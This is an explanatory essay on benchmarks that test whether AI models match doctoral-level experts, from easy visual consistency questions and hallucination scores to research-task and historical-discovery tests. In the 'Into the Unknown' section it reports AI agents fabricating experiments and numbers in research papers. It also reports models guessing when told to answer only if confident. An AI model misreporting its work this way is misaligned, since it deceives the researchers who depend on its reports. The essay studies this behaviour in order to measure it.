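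The formula also treats every error as final. If the model catches and fixes 80% of its errors before moving on, its accuracy per step rises from 95% to 99%, and it completes 82% of the chains instead of 36%. Catching that many errors is realistic in programming, where a failed test shows that something is wrong. A wrong date in a summary of a patient's medical history is much harder to catch, because the text looks fine.

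### Humanity's First Exam

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) measured consistency on questions that most people find easy. Google DeepMind released the benchmark on 24 November 2026, with 544 questions in 136 families of four. Each family has a seed question and three variants, which change the wording, objects or layout but keep the same logic. In one question, the model sees a picture of coffee mugs and has to count those at the front with no steam rising from them. In another, it has to name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

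A model passes a family of four questions only if it answers every question correctly on all four attempts, which takes 16 correct answers. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, reports that the models had no web search and could not run code.

The five best of the 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single attempt, and could solve every family when allowed four attempts. Under the 16-answer rule, however, they passed only 85.8% of the families on average, from 80.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon to 92.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra. Claude Fable 5.2 passed 73.7%, and the weakest model passed 18.6%.

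These figures also show how much the errors cluster. Astra answered 97.8% of the questions correctly on a single attempt. If its errors had been independent and equally likely on every question, it would have passed about 70% of the families (0.978^16). It passed 92.4%, so a few families must account for most of its errors. If nearly all the errors were in the 7.6% of families it failed, it got roughly 29% of the answers in those families wrong. A user would see near-perfect results on most kinds of question and frequent mistakes on a few.

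Mistakes in visual perception made up 73% of wrong answers. According to Rojas, the two largest groups were misjudged positions, directions or paths (31%) and miscounted objects (23%). Only 316 of the 544 questions include an image, so those questions produced, on average, at least roughly twice as many errors as the text-only ones. Letting the models reason for longer helped much less with images than with text.

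### Choosing questions that models had failed

Kelly and colleagues used social media posts about new models' elementary mistakes to list the basic skills involved, then wrote new questions for each skill. In May and June 2026 they tried the questions on five models: GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. A seed question qualified only if at least one model got it wrong at least once in four attempts. It also had to be easy to explain, solvable without special knowledge, and surprising for an advanced model to get wrong.

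Humanity's Last Exam had a much stricter filter. It accepted an exact-answer question only if all the leading models of the day failed it. The new exam required only one error in 20 attempts. If each attempt at an easy question had a 2% chance of error, about a third of easy questions would qualify by luck (1 − 0.98^20 ≈ 0.33). The new exam therefore probably mixes questions that are hard for models with questions that one model happened to miss once.

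The exam can't measure how often models fail at easy questions in general, because its filter removed every question that all five models answered correctly four times. Newer models would probably do well on those questions too, so their error rate on a random sample of easy questions is likely to be lower than the 2% to 4% that the leading models had on this exam.

Choosing questions this way is sensible for finding weak spots, though, because a random sample could easily miss them. The variants also help show whether a failure extends beyond the question that first exposed it.

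The filter may also have affected the ranking. Four of the five models on the panel came from Google and Anthropic, and OpenAI's models took the first two places for accuracy on a single attempt. If new models share some weaknesses with the same company's older models, the filter made the exam a little harder for Google's and Anthropic's models. A panel with equal numbers from each company would have avoided this problem.

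Selection probably raised the human score. According to Faisal, at least three of four human raters correctly answered each seed question in the final set, and the raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt. If questions were included only when the raters succeeded, new raters would probably do slightly worse, for the same reason that GPQA Diamond's validators did unusually well on questions they had helped to select. The raters' 90.8% should be compared with the leaders' 96% to 98%, which also comes from single attempts. The 85.8% requires 16 correct answers in a row, and many people would make at least one mistake in 16 questions of this kind.

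### Knowing when not to answer

Most exams don't penalize wrong answers, so a model gains nothing by admitting that it doesn't know something. Artificial Analysis (2025) pointed out that this gives models and the companies that train them an incentive to attempt every question. It accepted that a failed attempt can be useful in programming, but said that a model should never make up a fact.

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) is a test that penalises guessing. The original version had 6,000 short questions on 42 topics in business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. One question asks which Privy Council case decided in 2020 addressed remoteness of damage in contract law. The model works from memory, without tools, and is told to answer only if it is confident. Another model grades each response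 as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted.

Three figures come out of this. Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly. The net score subtracts the percentage of incorrect answers from the percentage of correct ones. The *hallucination rate* covers only the questions that the model did not get right:

hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)

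With this net score, a guess raises the score on average only if it is more likely to be right than wrong. Users may want a stricter rule. If a wrong answer does nine times as much harm as a right answer does good, the model should answer only when it is at least 90% sure.

The hallucination rate is easy to mistake for the share of all answers that are wrong. In late 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest accuracy on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, at 79%, and the highest net score, at 67. It therefore answered about 12% of the questions incorrectly. These 12 points are part of the 21% that it did not get right, which puts its hallucination rate at about 57%. (The score allows for a fallback model, so some of the answers may not be Fable's own.)

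Two Gemini 4 models, Carbon and Argon, had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. They guessed far less often than Fable when they lacked an answer, but they also got fewer questions right. Fable's versions took the top three places, and the third had a net score of 64, so neither Gemini model could have scored higher than that. At a 4% hallucination rate, a net score of at most 64 means an accuracy of at most about 65%.

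Which model is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If Argon answered 60% of the questions correctly, it would give wrong answers to 1.6% of them. It would then be the better choice once a wrong answer did about twice as much harm as a right answer did good.

A model can have a higher hallucination rate than another and still give fewer wrong answers. Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small model in the 2025 test, had a hallucination rate of 26%, but its accuracy was 16%, so it answered about 22% of the questions wrongly, nearly twice Fable's share. The two results come from different versions of the test. Version 1.1 dropped questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores, so the true difference is probably larger.

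GPT-5 answered 39% of the 2025 questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 81%, so it gave wrong answers to about half of them. This casts doubt on Altman's claim, made three months earlier when he introduced the model, that it was an expert in anything. But GPT-5 as sold could search the web, and Jackson and colleagues had tested the questions on models to make sure they were hard enough. Specialists working from memory might also have missed many of them. The result is better evidence that GPT-5 often guessed when instructed not to than that it knew less than people with doctorates.

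On this test in 2025, models from three different companies led in the six subject areas, so the model with the best overall score didn't lead in every field.

### Does uneven ability rule out the PhD label?

Hassabis objected in 2025 to calling models "PhD intelligences" because of this kind of unevenness. The case for his view is that people infer other abilities from the label. Someone who hires a physicist with a doctorate can assume, without testing, that the physicist can count mugs and read a sign, but can't assume the same about a model that has passed a physics exam. Kelly and colleagues expect inconsistent performance to confuse people about where models are worth using. Even if a model matches physicists on every exam question, the label may mislead people about abilities the exam didn't test.

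One reply is that human experts are uneven too. Many brilliant mathematicians would make poor lawyers, and people also get easy questions wrong. SimpleBench, a set of over 200 multiple-choice questions, many of them trick questions, has a human baseline of 83.7%, based on only nine people. The SimpleBench team used to state on its website that these people outperformed every model, including Claude Fable at 81.9%, but has since crossed this out.

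Human experts are uneven too, which is a good defence of a claim about one field. If a model does as well as chemists at chemistry, its weakness in law matters no more than theirs. The defence doesn't help a claim about "anything", because that claim compares the model with chemists in chemistry and with lawyers in law. Human experts' weaknesses are also more familiar. An employer knows roughly what a chemist can't do, but may have no idea which simple tasks a model will fail.

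Another reply is that the failures rarely matter in practice. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) compares models' mistakes on trick questions to human cognitive biases. Some models, for instance, suggested walking to a nearby car wash to get a car cleaned. Speaking only from personal impression, its author thought such mistakes were becoming harder to find and suspected that they had little practical importance.

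The reply is more convincing for riddles than for tasks that involve images. Epoch AI's staff laid out and labelled the parts of a piece of IKEA furniture, then asked models to find the step in the manual where each part first appears. The best models scored around 40%, while informal trials suggested that people could do the task in well under half an hour. Scientists also have to read diagrams, gels and microscope images, so a weakness in vision could affect work that requires a doctorate, though it would matter much less in pure mathematics. The University of Sydney's *AI is failing Humanity's Last Exam* (2026) sensibly advises people to write their own tests, based on the work they need done.

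Epoch AI also expects models to be better at catching such mistakes when they come up within a larger task. Humanity's First Exam can't test this, because Kelly and colleagues deliberately limited it to single responses without tools. An agent that can run a program, look up a source or measure an image may correct an error that would count against it on the exam.

Trying again is a weaker safeguard than it seems. If Astra's 2.2% of errors were spread evenly and independently, at least two of three attempts would be wrong only about 0.14% of the time. If the errors are instead concentrated in 7.6% of the families, with a 29% chance of error on each attempt, that happens about 1.5% of the time. A majority vote would then remove less than a third of the errors, because the model tends to repeat them. A check works better when it uses different evidence, such as a measurement or a source document.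 The model also has to detect when it needs a check, and a model that guesses at most of the facts it lacks may never look them up.

All of this evidence is consistent with Murati's claim about "specific tasks", since a model can be excellent at one task and unreliable at others. It contradicts Altman's claim if "anything" includes work that depends on looking carefully. By mid-2026, models newer than GPT-5 still solved no more than about a tenth of the visual puzzles that people solved almost without error. Whether a model can do an expert's job depends on how many mistakes remain after it has used its tools and checked its work, and a tester can find that out only by giving it whole jobs to do.

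## Testing research work instead of exam answers

Universities award doctorates for research, and exams leave out much of what research involves. An examiner has already chosen the question and made sure it has an answer. The candidate gets all the necessary numbers and no misleading ones, finishes within hours, and seldom has to defend the result. A doctoral student has to find a problem worth solving, notice when part of the data is faulty, keep going for weeks or months, and answer objections from experts. Ansari and colleagues, on whose corrected physics tests GPT-5.6 Sol scored so high, warn that those scores don't imply the model can do physics research from start to finish.

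### FrontierScience

*FrontierScience* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark that OpenAI built to get closer to research. For its Olympiad tier, 42 former medallists and national team coaches wrote new problems in the style of the international science olympiads, which are contests for school pupils. Each problem has a short answer, such as a number, a formula or a phrase. For the Research tier, 45 professors, postdoctoral researchers and doctoral candidates wrote problems that could come up during a research project and should take at least three to five hours to solve. OpenAI published 100 Olympiad and 60 Research problems and kept more than 500 others private to help detect contamination.

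One Research problem describes a two-stage method for making an electrically conducting plastic. The solver has to explain why the chemists chose two stages, how the second stage works, and which features of the molecule affect its conductivity. The grader can't check this explanation against a single number, so they use a *rubric*, a list of things a good answer contains, with points for each. Every Research problem has its own ten-point rubric, and an answer passes if it earns at least seven points.

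Another problem is about waves in a plasma, a gas of charged particles. Its rubric gives one point for keeping only the first two terms of an infinite sum, which takes almost no work because the question states that two terms are enough. It gives another point for the general equation for the waves' frequency, and 1.5 for the condition under which the waves become unstable. An answer that gets everything right except that condition scores 8.5 and passes.

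GPT-5.2 scored 77% on the Olympiad tier and 25% on the Research tier. GPT-5, which Altman called a "PhD-level expert in anything", also scored 25% on Research. The Decoder lists Claude Opus 4.5 at 71% on Olympiad and 18% on Research, and Grok 4, which Musk had called "better than Ph.D. level", at 66% and 16%.

These scores don't refute Altman's or Musk's claim, although they look bad for both men. Wang and colleagues didn't test any people, so nobody knows how often a chemist with a doctorate would reach the seven-point pass mark, which is the question writers' idea of a successful answer. They left a human baseline to later work because each problem may need experts in its exact speciality. As with Humanity's Last Exam, finding those experts would be harder than paying them. At GPQA's hourly rate, three to five hours on each Research problem would cost $18,000 to $30,000 in total.

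The gap between the tiers also depends on the pass mark, since a lower one would raise the Research scores but not change the Olympiad scores. Small differences between models are weak evidence that one is better. Wang and colleagues were surprised that GPT-5 beat the newer GPT-5.1 by about 6 points on Research, but a score of 25% on only 60 problems has a standard error of up to 5.6 points, even with 30 attempts per problem.

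Human scores do exist for olympiad problems. *ScienceArena* (2026) tested models on exams from real contests. Gemini 3.1 Pro earned 29.45 of 30 marks on the theory part of the 2025 International Physics Olympiad, slightly more than the best contestant. On the 2025 chemistry exams it earned 48.95 of 60, enough for a gold medal but well below the winner's 57.1. Both sets of exams were public before the model was released, so it may have been trained on them.

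Research scores rose quickly during 2026. The Apodex Team's *Apodex 1.1* (2026), a developer's report on its own model, lists 33.9% for GPT-5.5, 38.0% for Meta's Muse Spark and 55.0% for DeepSeek V4 Flash. Apodex 1.1 scored 55.0% alone and 63.3% when it could direct a team of agents. Better research ability may explain only part of the rise, because Apodex 1.1 could use tools, while Wang and colleagues had tested their models without web browsing, and the 60 problems had been public for months by August.

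The pass mark also exaggerates small improvements. The team of agents raised Apodex 1.1's pass rate by 8.3 percentage points, or five problems out of 60, but its average rubric score rose only from 6.7 to 6.9. Many answers probably score close to the pass mark of seven, so a slightly more generous grader could raise the pass rate by about as much as the extra agents did.

The newest models are also far from perfect on other research-level questions. On *FrontierMat* (2026), a set of materials science problems, GPT-6 Astra scored 53.7% and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 47.3%. An open model with 35 billion parameters went from 36.7% to 55.4% after extra training on the subject, so the general models fell short partly because they lacked specialist knowledge.

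### How far to trust a rubric and a model as grader

Wang and colleagues had GPT-5 grade all the answers, including its own. They say that when it used the rubric, its judgements did not differ meaningfully from human ones, but they acknowledge that this method is less objective than checking a number.

Other studies support the use of rubrics, with reservations. In *FrontierFinance* (2026), a test of financial work, a model judge's scores correlated with human experts' scores at 0.20 without a rubric and 0.63 with one. This comparison may overstate the rubric's benefit, because a person without financial expertise wrote the no-rubric prompt. Even with the rubric, the judge was much less consistent than the human graders, whose scores correlated with the lead expert's at 0.97.

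*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) is more encouraging. With a rubric, small and cheap models gave exam answers the same scores as the most expensive ones, and the choice of judge explained only 0.2% of the variation in scores. The judges didn't favour long answers or answers from related models, which makes GPT-5 a less worrying choice of judge for FrontierScience. Without the rubric, scores rose and the judges agreed less. But nearly all the benefit came from the rubric's official answer, which an open research problem may not have. Agreement between judges also doesn't prove that they are right, since they could all give credit for the same plausible mistake.

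*SoK* (2026), a review of ways to grade written legal answers, also finds that a rubric written for the specific task does the most to make automatic graders agree with human ones. It adds that experts often disagree with each other and that a question can have several defensible answers. Because a rubric contains only what its writers thought of, a solver who finds a better method can lose points for skipping steps that method doesn't need.

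OpenAI's role is another problem, because it wrote the test, supplied the judge and announced that its own model had come first. However, Wang and colleagues expect the test to be harder for OpenAI's models than for others, because the question writers tried their drafts on OpenAI's internal models and discarded or changed any questions those models solved. A company can also choose which competitors to test. OpenAI's life sciences benchmark, LifeSciBench, ranked the company's GPT-Rosalind above GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro but left out Anthropic's models, as Buntz (2026) noted in *OpenAI research and product leads detail GPT-Rosalind capabilities and benchmarks*.

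### Messy data

FrontierScience gives the solver a tidy description of the problem. In OpenAI's *Introducing GeneBench-Pro* (2026), the solver gets a messy biological dataset, a few lines about the experiment and a quantity to estimate. The solver has to work out which data to exclude or adjust, and change its plan if an early check reveals a fault. OpenAI simulated the data, so it knows the true answers and doesn't need a rubric. OpenAI also adjusted the 129 problems so that any reasonable analysis gives an accepted answer and the likely mistakes don't.

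GPT-5.6 Sol solved 28.7% of them, or 31.5% in its Pro mode. When work on the original, easier GeneBench began, GPT-5 scored below 5%. In June, OpenAI thought models might saturate the new version by the end of 2026. Lex Flagel, an outside reviewer, thought most agents failed on faults in the data, such as samples with swapped ancestry labels, because they weren't cautious enough.

Reviewers estimated that a typical problem would take an expert 20 to 40 hours. At OpenAI's figure of $200 an hour, that would cost $4,000 to $8,000, compared with several dollars for the model. The real saving is smaller because more than two thirds of the model's answers are wrong, and a user who can't tell which ones has to pay somebody to check.

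### Twelve problems and a published method to beat

*Benchmarking LLM Abilities on Postdoc-Level Natural Science Problems* (Avanesyan, Boldyrev and colleagues, 2026) introduces STEMBench, a benchmark with four problems from high-energy physics, three from astrophysics and five from neuroscience. Each problem is scored with the measure that researchers in the field already use to compare methods, rather than with a rubric or an answer key.

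Each problem comes with two reference scores, or *anchors*. The lower anchor is the score of a submission that uses no knowledge of the subject, such as one that gives the same average guess for every case. The expert anchor is the score of a published method, which the team reproduced and ran on the same data. The anchors make a model's score interpretable even when nobody knows what a perfect score would be.

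One of the astrophysics problems concerns the Sun's magnetic field. The field splits and polarises certain lines in the spectrum of sunlight, so astronomers can infer the field from the light. The agent gets 100,000 simulated spectra with the correct answers, then 10,000 without. For each spectrum in the second set, it has to estimate 11 properties, including the strength and direction of the field and the speed of the gas. This is difficult because different conditions can produce almost the same light. For instance, a weak field across a whole pixel of the image can look very similar to a strong field in part of it.

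The agent therefore gives three numbers for each property: a middle estimate, a low value that the truth should fall below only 10% of the time, and a high value that it should exceed only 10% of the time. The penalty for a number *q* at percentile τ, when the truth is *y*, is

loss = max(τ(*y* − *q*), (τ − 1)(*y* − *q*))

Suppose the gas moves at 2 km/s. A high value of 3 km/s gives a loss of 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, while a high value of 1 km/s gives a loss of 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, because the true speed should rarely exceed the high value. An agent that gives a falsely narrow range loses more than one whose range is wide enough to reflect its uncertainty. The scorer compares the average loss with that of the constant guess to get a recovery score, *R*. The agent also submits a program that calculates the spectrum from the 11 properties, and a second score, *F*, measures how well the result matches the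 observed light. *F* counts only through √(*R* × *F*), so a program that reproduces the light from the wrong properties scores close to zero.

On this problem, the lower anchor is 0.009 and the expert anchor is 0.624. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 0.78 over three runs, about 125% of the distance from the lower anchor to the expert anchor. Claude Opus 5 averaged 0.57, or 91% of the distance, but its best run scored 0.85, higher than any of Gemini's. The ranking therefore depends on whether the user gets one attempt or can pick the best of three.

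| Problem | Lower anchor | Expert anchor | Best model mean | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search for new particles | 0.33 | 0.91 | 0.93 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| Identifying top quarks | 0.06 | 0.88 | 0.94 | Claude Opus 5 |
| Flagging unusual collisions | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.32 | GLM 5.2 |
| Solar magnetic field, simulated | 0.01 | 0.62 | 0.78 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| Solar magnetic field, real data | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.82 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
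| Classifying supernovae | 0.42 | 0.85 | 0.94 | Claude Opus 5 |
| Identifying a brain model from its signals | 0.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| Uncertainty in a Higgs boson measurement | 0.40 | 0.69 | 0.48 | Claude Opus 5 |
| Detecting autism from brain scans | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.29 | GLM 5.2 |
| Predicting a brain model's response to stimulation | 0.10 | 0.72 | 0.31 | Claude Opus 5 |
| Recovering a brain model's settings | 0.125 | 0.515 | 0.42 | Claude Opus 5 |
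| Recovering brain activity from blood-flow signals | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.19 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |

On each of the first seven problems, at least one model's mean beat the expert anchor. This result uses the best of eight models for each problem separately. Gemini 3.1 Pro beat the anchor on six problems, and no other model did so on more than three. Claude Opus 5 had the best mean on five problems and a mean that rounded to 0.00 on three others. Of the 288 runs, 88 scored exactly zero. A researcher who picked one model and ran it once would often do much worse than the published method.

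A reproduced method is also easier to beat than a living expert, who would start from it, look at where it fails on this dataset and improve it. The models may have read about the method in training, so they didn't have to invent it. They also received a detailed description of the scoring rule, while the team reproduced the expert methods without consulting the scoring program, so the models had a better chance to aim at the score. On the problem about unusual collisions, the best single run scored 0.48, more than twice the expert anchor, which suggests that a competent specialist tuning an existing method would be much harder to beat than the anchor.

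The time limit had the opposite effect. Each run had one hour and a single modest graphics processor, and at least 15 of DeepSeek V4 Pro's 36 runs hit the limit. In an earlier pilot, Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 0.84 on top quarks with one hour and 0.94 with two and a half, though other changes to the set-up may explain part of the gain. None of the eight models came from OpenAI. Avanesyan and colleagues plan to check whether specialists would rank submissions in the same order as the automatic scores.

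### Writing the whole paper

*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a less defined job than STEMBench, where the agent knows exactly what to maximise. Ten scientists, mostly from US national laboratories, proposed 15 unpublished follow-ups to their own papers and listed the conditions a successful one would have to meet. About half are explorations with no single number to improve, such as finding out how much hardware noise a quantum algorithm can tolerate. The agent received the original paper with its code and data, the proposed direction and the full list of conditions. It then had to run the experiments and write the paper, with internet access and no time limit.

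The scientist still chooses the problem, so the AI's work resembles the early work of a doctoral student whose adviser has suggested a topic. It also resembles the job of the AI "research intern" that OpenAI has promised, and is close to the thesis-writing standard that a commenter proposed under Fortnow's blog post.

Nine agents wrote 135 papers, spending an average of more than 14 hours on each. To pass, a paper had to be honest, complete and good enough to meet the scientist's conditions. None passed, most often because of dishonesty. Of the 135 papers, 114 failed the integrity check, typically because they described work the agent had never done or gave numbers that contradicted the agent's own records. GPT-6 Astra passed that check on 11 of its 15 papers, GPT-5.6 Sol on six, Claude Opus 5.5 on four, and the other six agents on none.

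A doctoral student who reported experiments they hadn't run could lose the degree, so this is stronger evidence against a broad PhD-level claim than a low exam score. But a paper failed if it missed a single item on the list, and no human-written papers were graded the same way, so nobody knows how many students would pass. With no successes in 15 attempts, an agent's true pass rate could still be as high as 18%. GPT-6 Astra also graded the papers and may have been more lenient with its own, but that can't explain the overall result, because those failed too. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 came out later and weren't tested.

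### Burnham's four ways out

Greg Burnham, who leads the benchmarking team at Epoch AI, argued in its newsletter in May 2026 that the usual recipe for reasoning tests was obsolete. The recipe calls for text-only tasks that are easy to grade, that experts can finish within several hours, and that experts do better than models. GPQA followed it and lasted two years. Burnham argued that tasks with all four properties have nearly run out, so the makers of a new test should give up at least one of them.

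They can add images, which he thinks models handle less well than text. They can make the tasks longer, for example with a series of card games in which a player has to improve from one game to the next. They can accept answers that are hard to grade, or set tasks beyond human experts, such as unsolved mathematical problems whose solutions a computer can check. FrontierScience's Research tier uses answers that are hard to grade, and *Into the Unknown* does too, with longer tasks. STEMBench is scored automatically and lets models score higher than an expert.

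For answers that are hard to grade, Burnham wants to use institutions in which people already judge each other's work. His example is the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, whose official judges graded AI proofs by the same criteria as the contestants' proofs. Google submitted its solutions anonymously. Two judges score each solution from a detailed rubric, argue about the score, and extend the rubric when a solution takes an unexpected approach. Extending the rubric deals with the main weakness of a fixed one, and the contestants' existing scores provide a human comparison. Burnham suggests doing the same with conference papers, law review articles and short-story contests.

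His colleague Tom Adamczewski proposed that academic reviewers might spend 5% or 10% of their reviewing time on AI papers, perhaps paid by the AI companies. Adamczewski would like researchers to work out how to use models well as judges, but Burnham accepts them only for very specific rubric items and doubts their broader judgements of quality.

Peer review would be a less reliable test than the Olympiad. A careful judge can find any gap in a mathematical proof because the whole argument is on the page, but a paper about a simulation depends on work that the referee usually doesn't see. Lee and colleagues detected false claims by comparing each paper with its code and logs, and a referee who read only the paper might have missed many of them. To test AI papers this way, a journal would have to demand the code and logs and pay someone to go through them.

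These tests cost far more than exams. The reviewers estimate that having one expert attempt each GeneBench-Pro problem would cost between $516,000 and $1 million, at least four times the cost of all of GPQA. Anson, the host of the Epoch AI discussion, mentioned benchmarks that cost millions of dollars to build. Adamczewski thinks the benefits may grow along with the costs, because knowing what AI can do becomes more valuable as AI improves. Human grading is also more affordable when a test has ten long tasks instead of a thousand short ones.

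Time is a harder constraint, because if a benchmark takes six months to build, models may have mastered it by the time it is ready. Burnham suggests trying a few sample tasks first, and he points out that researchers learn something even from a test that models solve on the day of its release.

The main drawback of such trials is that they make models harder to compare. Anybody can run a new model on GPQA within hours of its release, but an Olympiad takes place once a year, with new problems and new contestants. Burnham considers slower scores acceptable and suggests repeating such trials every four months or so. Even that may be too slow for someone checking a claim made at a product launch, because the company could be selling a different model by the time the judges finish.

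## Testing whether a model could have made a past discovery

If a model is trained only on text written up to a certain year, testers can see whether it arrives at what people discovered next. They can check its answer against textbooks, whereas it often takes years to tell whether new research is right.

Demis Hassabis proposed such a test at the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. According to Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* (2026), he would train a system only on knowledge available up to 1911, then see whether it could derive a breakthrough like general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. "If that is possible, that would be AGI," he said. 虎嗅网's *Google DeepMind CEO测试AI创造力* (2026) describes a variant in which the knowledge stops at 1901 and the system must derive special relativity, which Einstein published in 1905.

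An *Einstein test* of this kind tests Einstein-level claims much more directly than an exam does. It is a less convincing test for AGI as Hassabis defines it, because a system could conceivably rediscover general relativity and still fail at simple tasks such as counting coffee mugs.

### What physicists knew in 1911

Special relativity assumes that the laws of physics are the same for everyone moving at a constant velocity, and that everyone measures the same speed of light. Einstein showed that time must then pass differently for different observers. A clock moving past an observer at speed *v* runs slow by a factor of √(1 − *v*²/*c*²), where *c* is the speed of light.

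Newton's theory of gravity didn't fit with special relativity. In Newton's theory, the Sun pulls on the Earth instantly across empty space, but in special relativity no influence travels faster than light. Special relativity also left out acceleration.

Observations gave physicists almost no reason to replace Newton's theory, though. According to *LLMs can’t jump* (Zahavy, 2026), the only known anomaly was a tiny shift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had blamed on an undiscovered planet called Vulcan. Experiments had also confirmed, to about one part in a billion, that the mass that resists acceleration equals the mass that gravity pulls on. This equality is why all objects fall at the same rate in a vacuum. Newton's theory was consistent with it but didn't explain it.

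In 1907, Einstein realized that a person falling from a roof feels no gravity. Conversely, a physicist in a closed lift accelerating through empty space would see dropped objects "fall" to the floor together, just as they do on Earth. Einstein concluded that gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable, which he called the *equivalence principle*. It implies that gravity bends light and slows clocks.

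He still lacked the geometry. In general relativity, matter curves space and time, and a falling object follows the straightest available path through them. The final equations are

*R*ᵢₖ − ½*g*ᵢₖ*R* = −κ*T*ᵢₖ

The left side describes the curvature, the right side describes the matter and energy that cause it, and κ is a constant that sets the strength of gravity. Mathematicians had worked out the geometry of curved spaces in the nineteenth century, but Einstein began to master it only in 1912, with help from his friend Marcel Grossmann. The two nearly had the answer in 1913 but dropped it because they wrongly believed it contradicted Newton's law where gravity is weak. Einstein then spent two years defending a different set of equations before he returned to the correct approach in November 1915.

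The cutoff date determines what the test measures. Einstein had published the equivalence principle by 1907 and used it again in a 1911 paper on the bending of light. A model with all the physics of 1911 could read about the principle and would mainly have to connect it with existing mathematics. A model with a cutoff of 1901 would have to give up the idea that time is the same for everyone, which is a different kind of achievement and perhaps a harder one.

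### A fuller protocol

In May 2026 five researchers published a detailed procedure they called the Einstein Test. An AI system's developers first give a testing team its architecture and training method. A committee of experts then picks a historical breakthrough without telling the developers in advance, so they can't prepare for it, for example by building in tools for curved geometry.

Next, the committee assembles a dataset of everything known before the breakthrough and nothing from after it. The system can train on this dataset and consult it during the test. It can also use simulations of the physical world, but the testers check that it had no other source of knowledge.

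The testing team then tells the system which unsolved problems of the period to work on. The five researchers warn that this guidance must not highlight facts that became important only in hindsight, but their own example does. For special relativity, they suggest asking the system to explain time dilation, the slowing of moving clocks. Nobody had observed this before Einstein's theory predicted it in 1905, so the question contains part of the answer.

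Another team of experts acts as research assistants. When the system requests the result of an experiment, they supply it if scientists of the period had done the experiment or could have. If the experiment was beyond the techniques of the day, they say so. The system can then propose its own approach, and the experts must get the experiment done.

This rule could give a model more help than Einstein had. Astronomers in 1911 could photograph stars near the Sun during an eclipse, so a system that asked for such photographs would learn how much the Sun bends starlight. Einstein had to wait until 1919 for that measurement. But the system would get the data only if it thought to ask.

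The run ends when the system reports success, presents a wrong answer as correct, or gives up. The system passes if its solution is formally equivalent to the historical one or better than it.

Einstein would have failed under this stopping rule, because he published the wrong equations in 1913 and thought at first that only details remained. A more lenient rule would allow several submissions, but the system would then learn from each rejection that its answer was wrong, which nobody could have told Einstein with certainty. A fair compromise might be to let the system withdraw an answer if it finds the fault without help.

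Many details of the proposal are deliberately left open, including the limits on time and computing, how many discoveries a system must reproduce, and how to decide whether two theories are equivalent.

### Two models with old knowledge

The attempts so far are much simpler. Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained Machina Mirabilis, a model with 3.3 billion parameters, on text from before 1900. Hla hoped it would produce quantum mechanics and both theories of relativity, according to *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), a Chinese newspaper report on an article in *Nature*.

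Hla gave Machina Mirabilis descriptions of effects that physicists of the time could already observe, such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal. Einstein explained this effect in 1905 by proposing that light carries energy in separate packets, or quanta. The model once answered that light breaks up into a great many independent pulses, which sounds similar. Hla also gave it Einstein's thought experiment about the lift. In most cases the model failed, writing plausible sentences in the language of old physics without seeming to understand how the effects were related.

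The answer about pulses is weaker evidence than it looks. Newton had already described light as a stream of particles, so a model that imitates old books will sometimes produce a similar answer. Einstein added that the energy of each packet of light is proportional to the light's frequency, which explains why faint violet light can free electrons from a metal when bright red light can't. An answer without that relation leaves this main puzzle unsolved, but a reader who knows the history can easily mistake it for one that is almost correct.

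In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe talkie, a larger model with 13 billion parameters. They trained it on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English text from before 1931, taken from books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court cases. They chose that date because works published before then are out of copyright in the United States.

A 1930 cutoff is too late to test whether a model could have discovered relativity, and Levine and colleagues don't report any discovery test. They suggest some later inventions as targets, including the helicopter Igor Sikorsky patented in 1935 and Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers. They ran a more basic test, giving Talkie nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from *The New York Times* and calculating how surprising the text was to the model. Surprise rose for events after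 the cutoff, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off.

Levine and colleagues also tested whether models trained on no text about digital computers could learn to program. They gave the models a few example programs in Python, a modern programming language, and 100 attempts at each new problem. The models did far worse than those trained on the web, though larger ones did slightly better. Every correct solution was either a single line or a small change to one of the examples. One prompt included a function that encoded a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and Talkie wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. The researchers think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. That is possible, but a model that made random small edits could also find the answer within 100 attempts.

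### Leaks

Levine and colleagues call models like Talkie free of contamination by construction, but they found that later knowledge had leaked into theirs. An earlier version with 7 billion parameters could identify Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and name his laws. The 13-billion-parameter version also contains information about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War. According to 张, it sometimes answers questions about the 1950s correctly.

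Modern text gets in because libraries misdate documents and because new editions of old books contain modern introductions and footnotes. The team filtered the text with a program that looks for phrases from the wrong period. Even if the program let through only one token in 10,000, about 26 million tokens of later text would remain, roughly the length of 200 books, and one modern preface to Einstein's papers among them could spoil the test.

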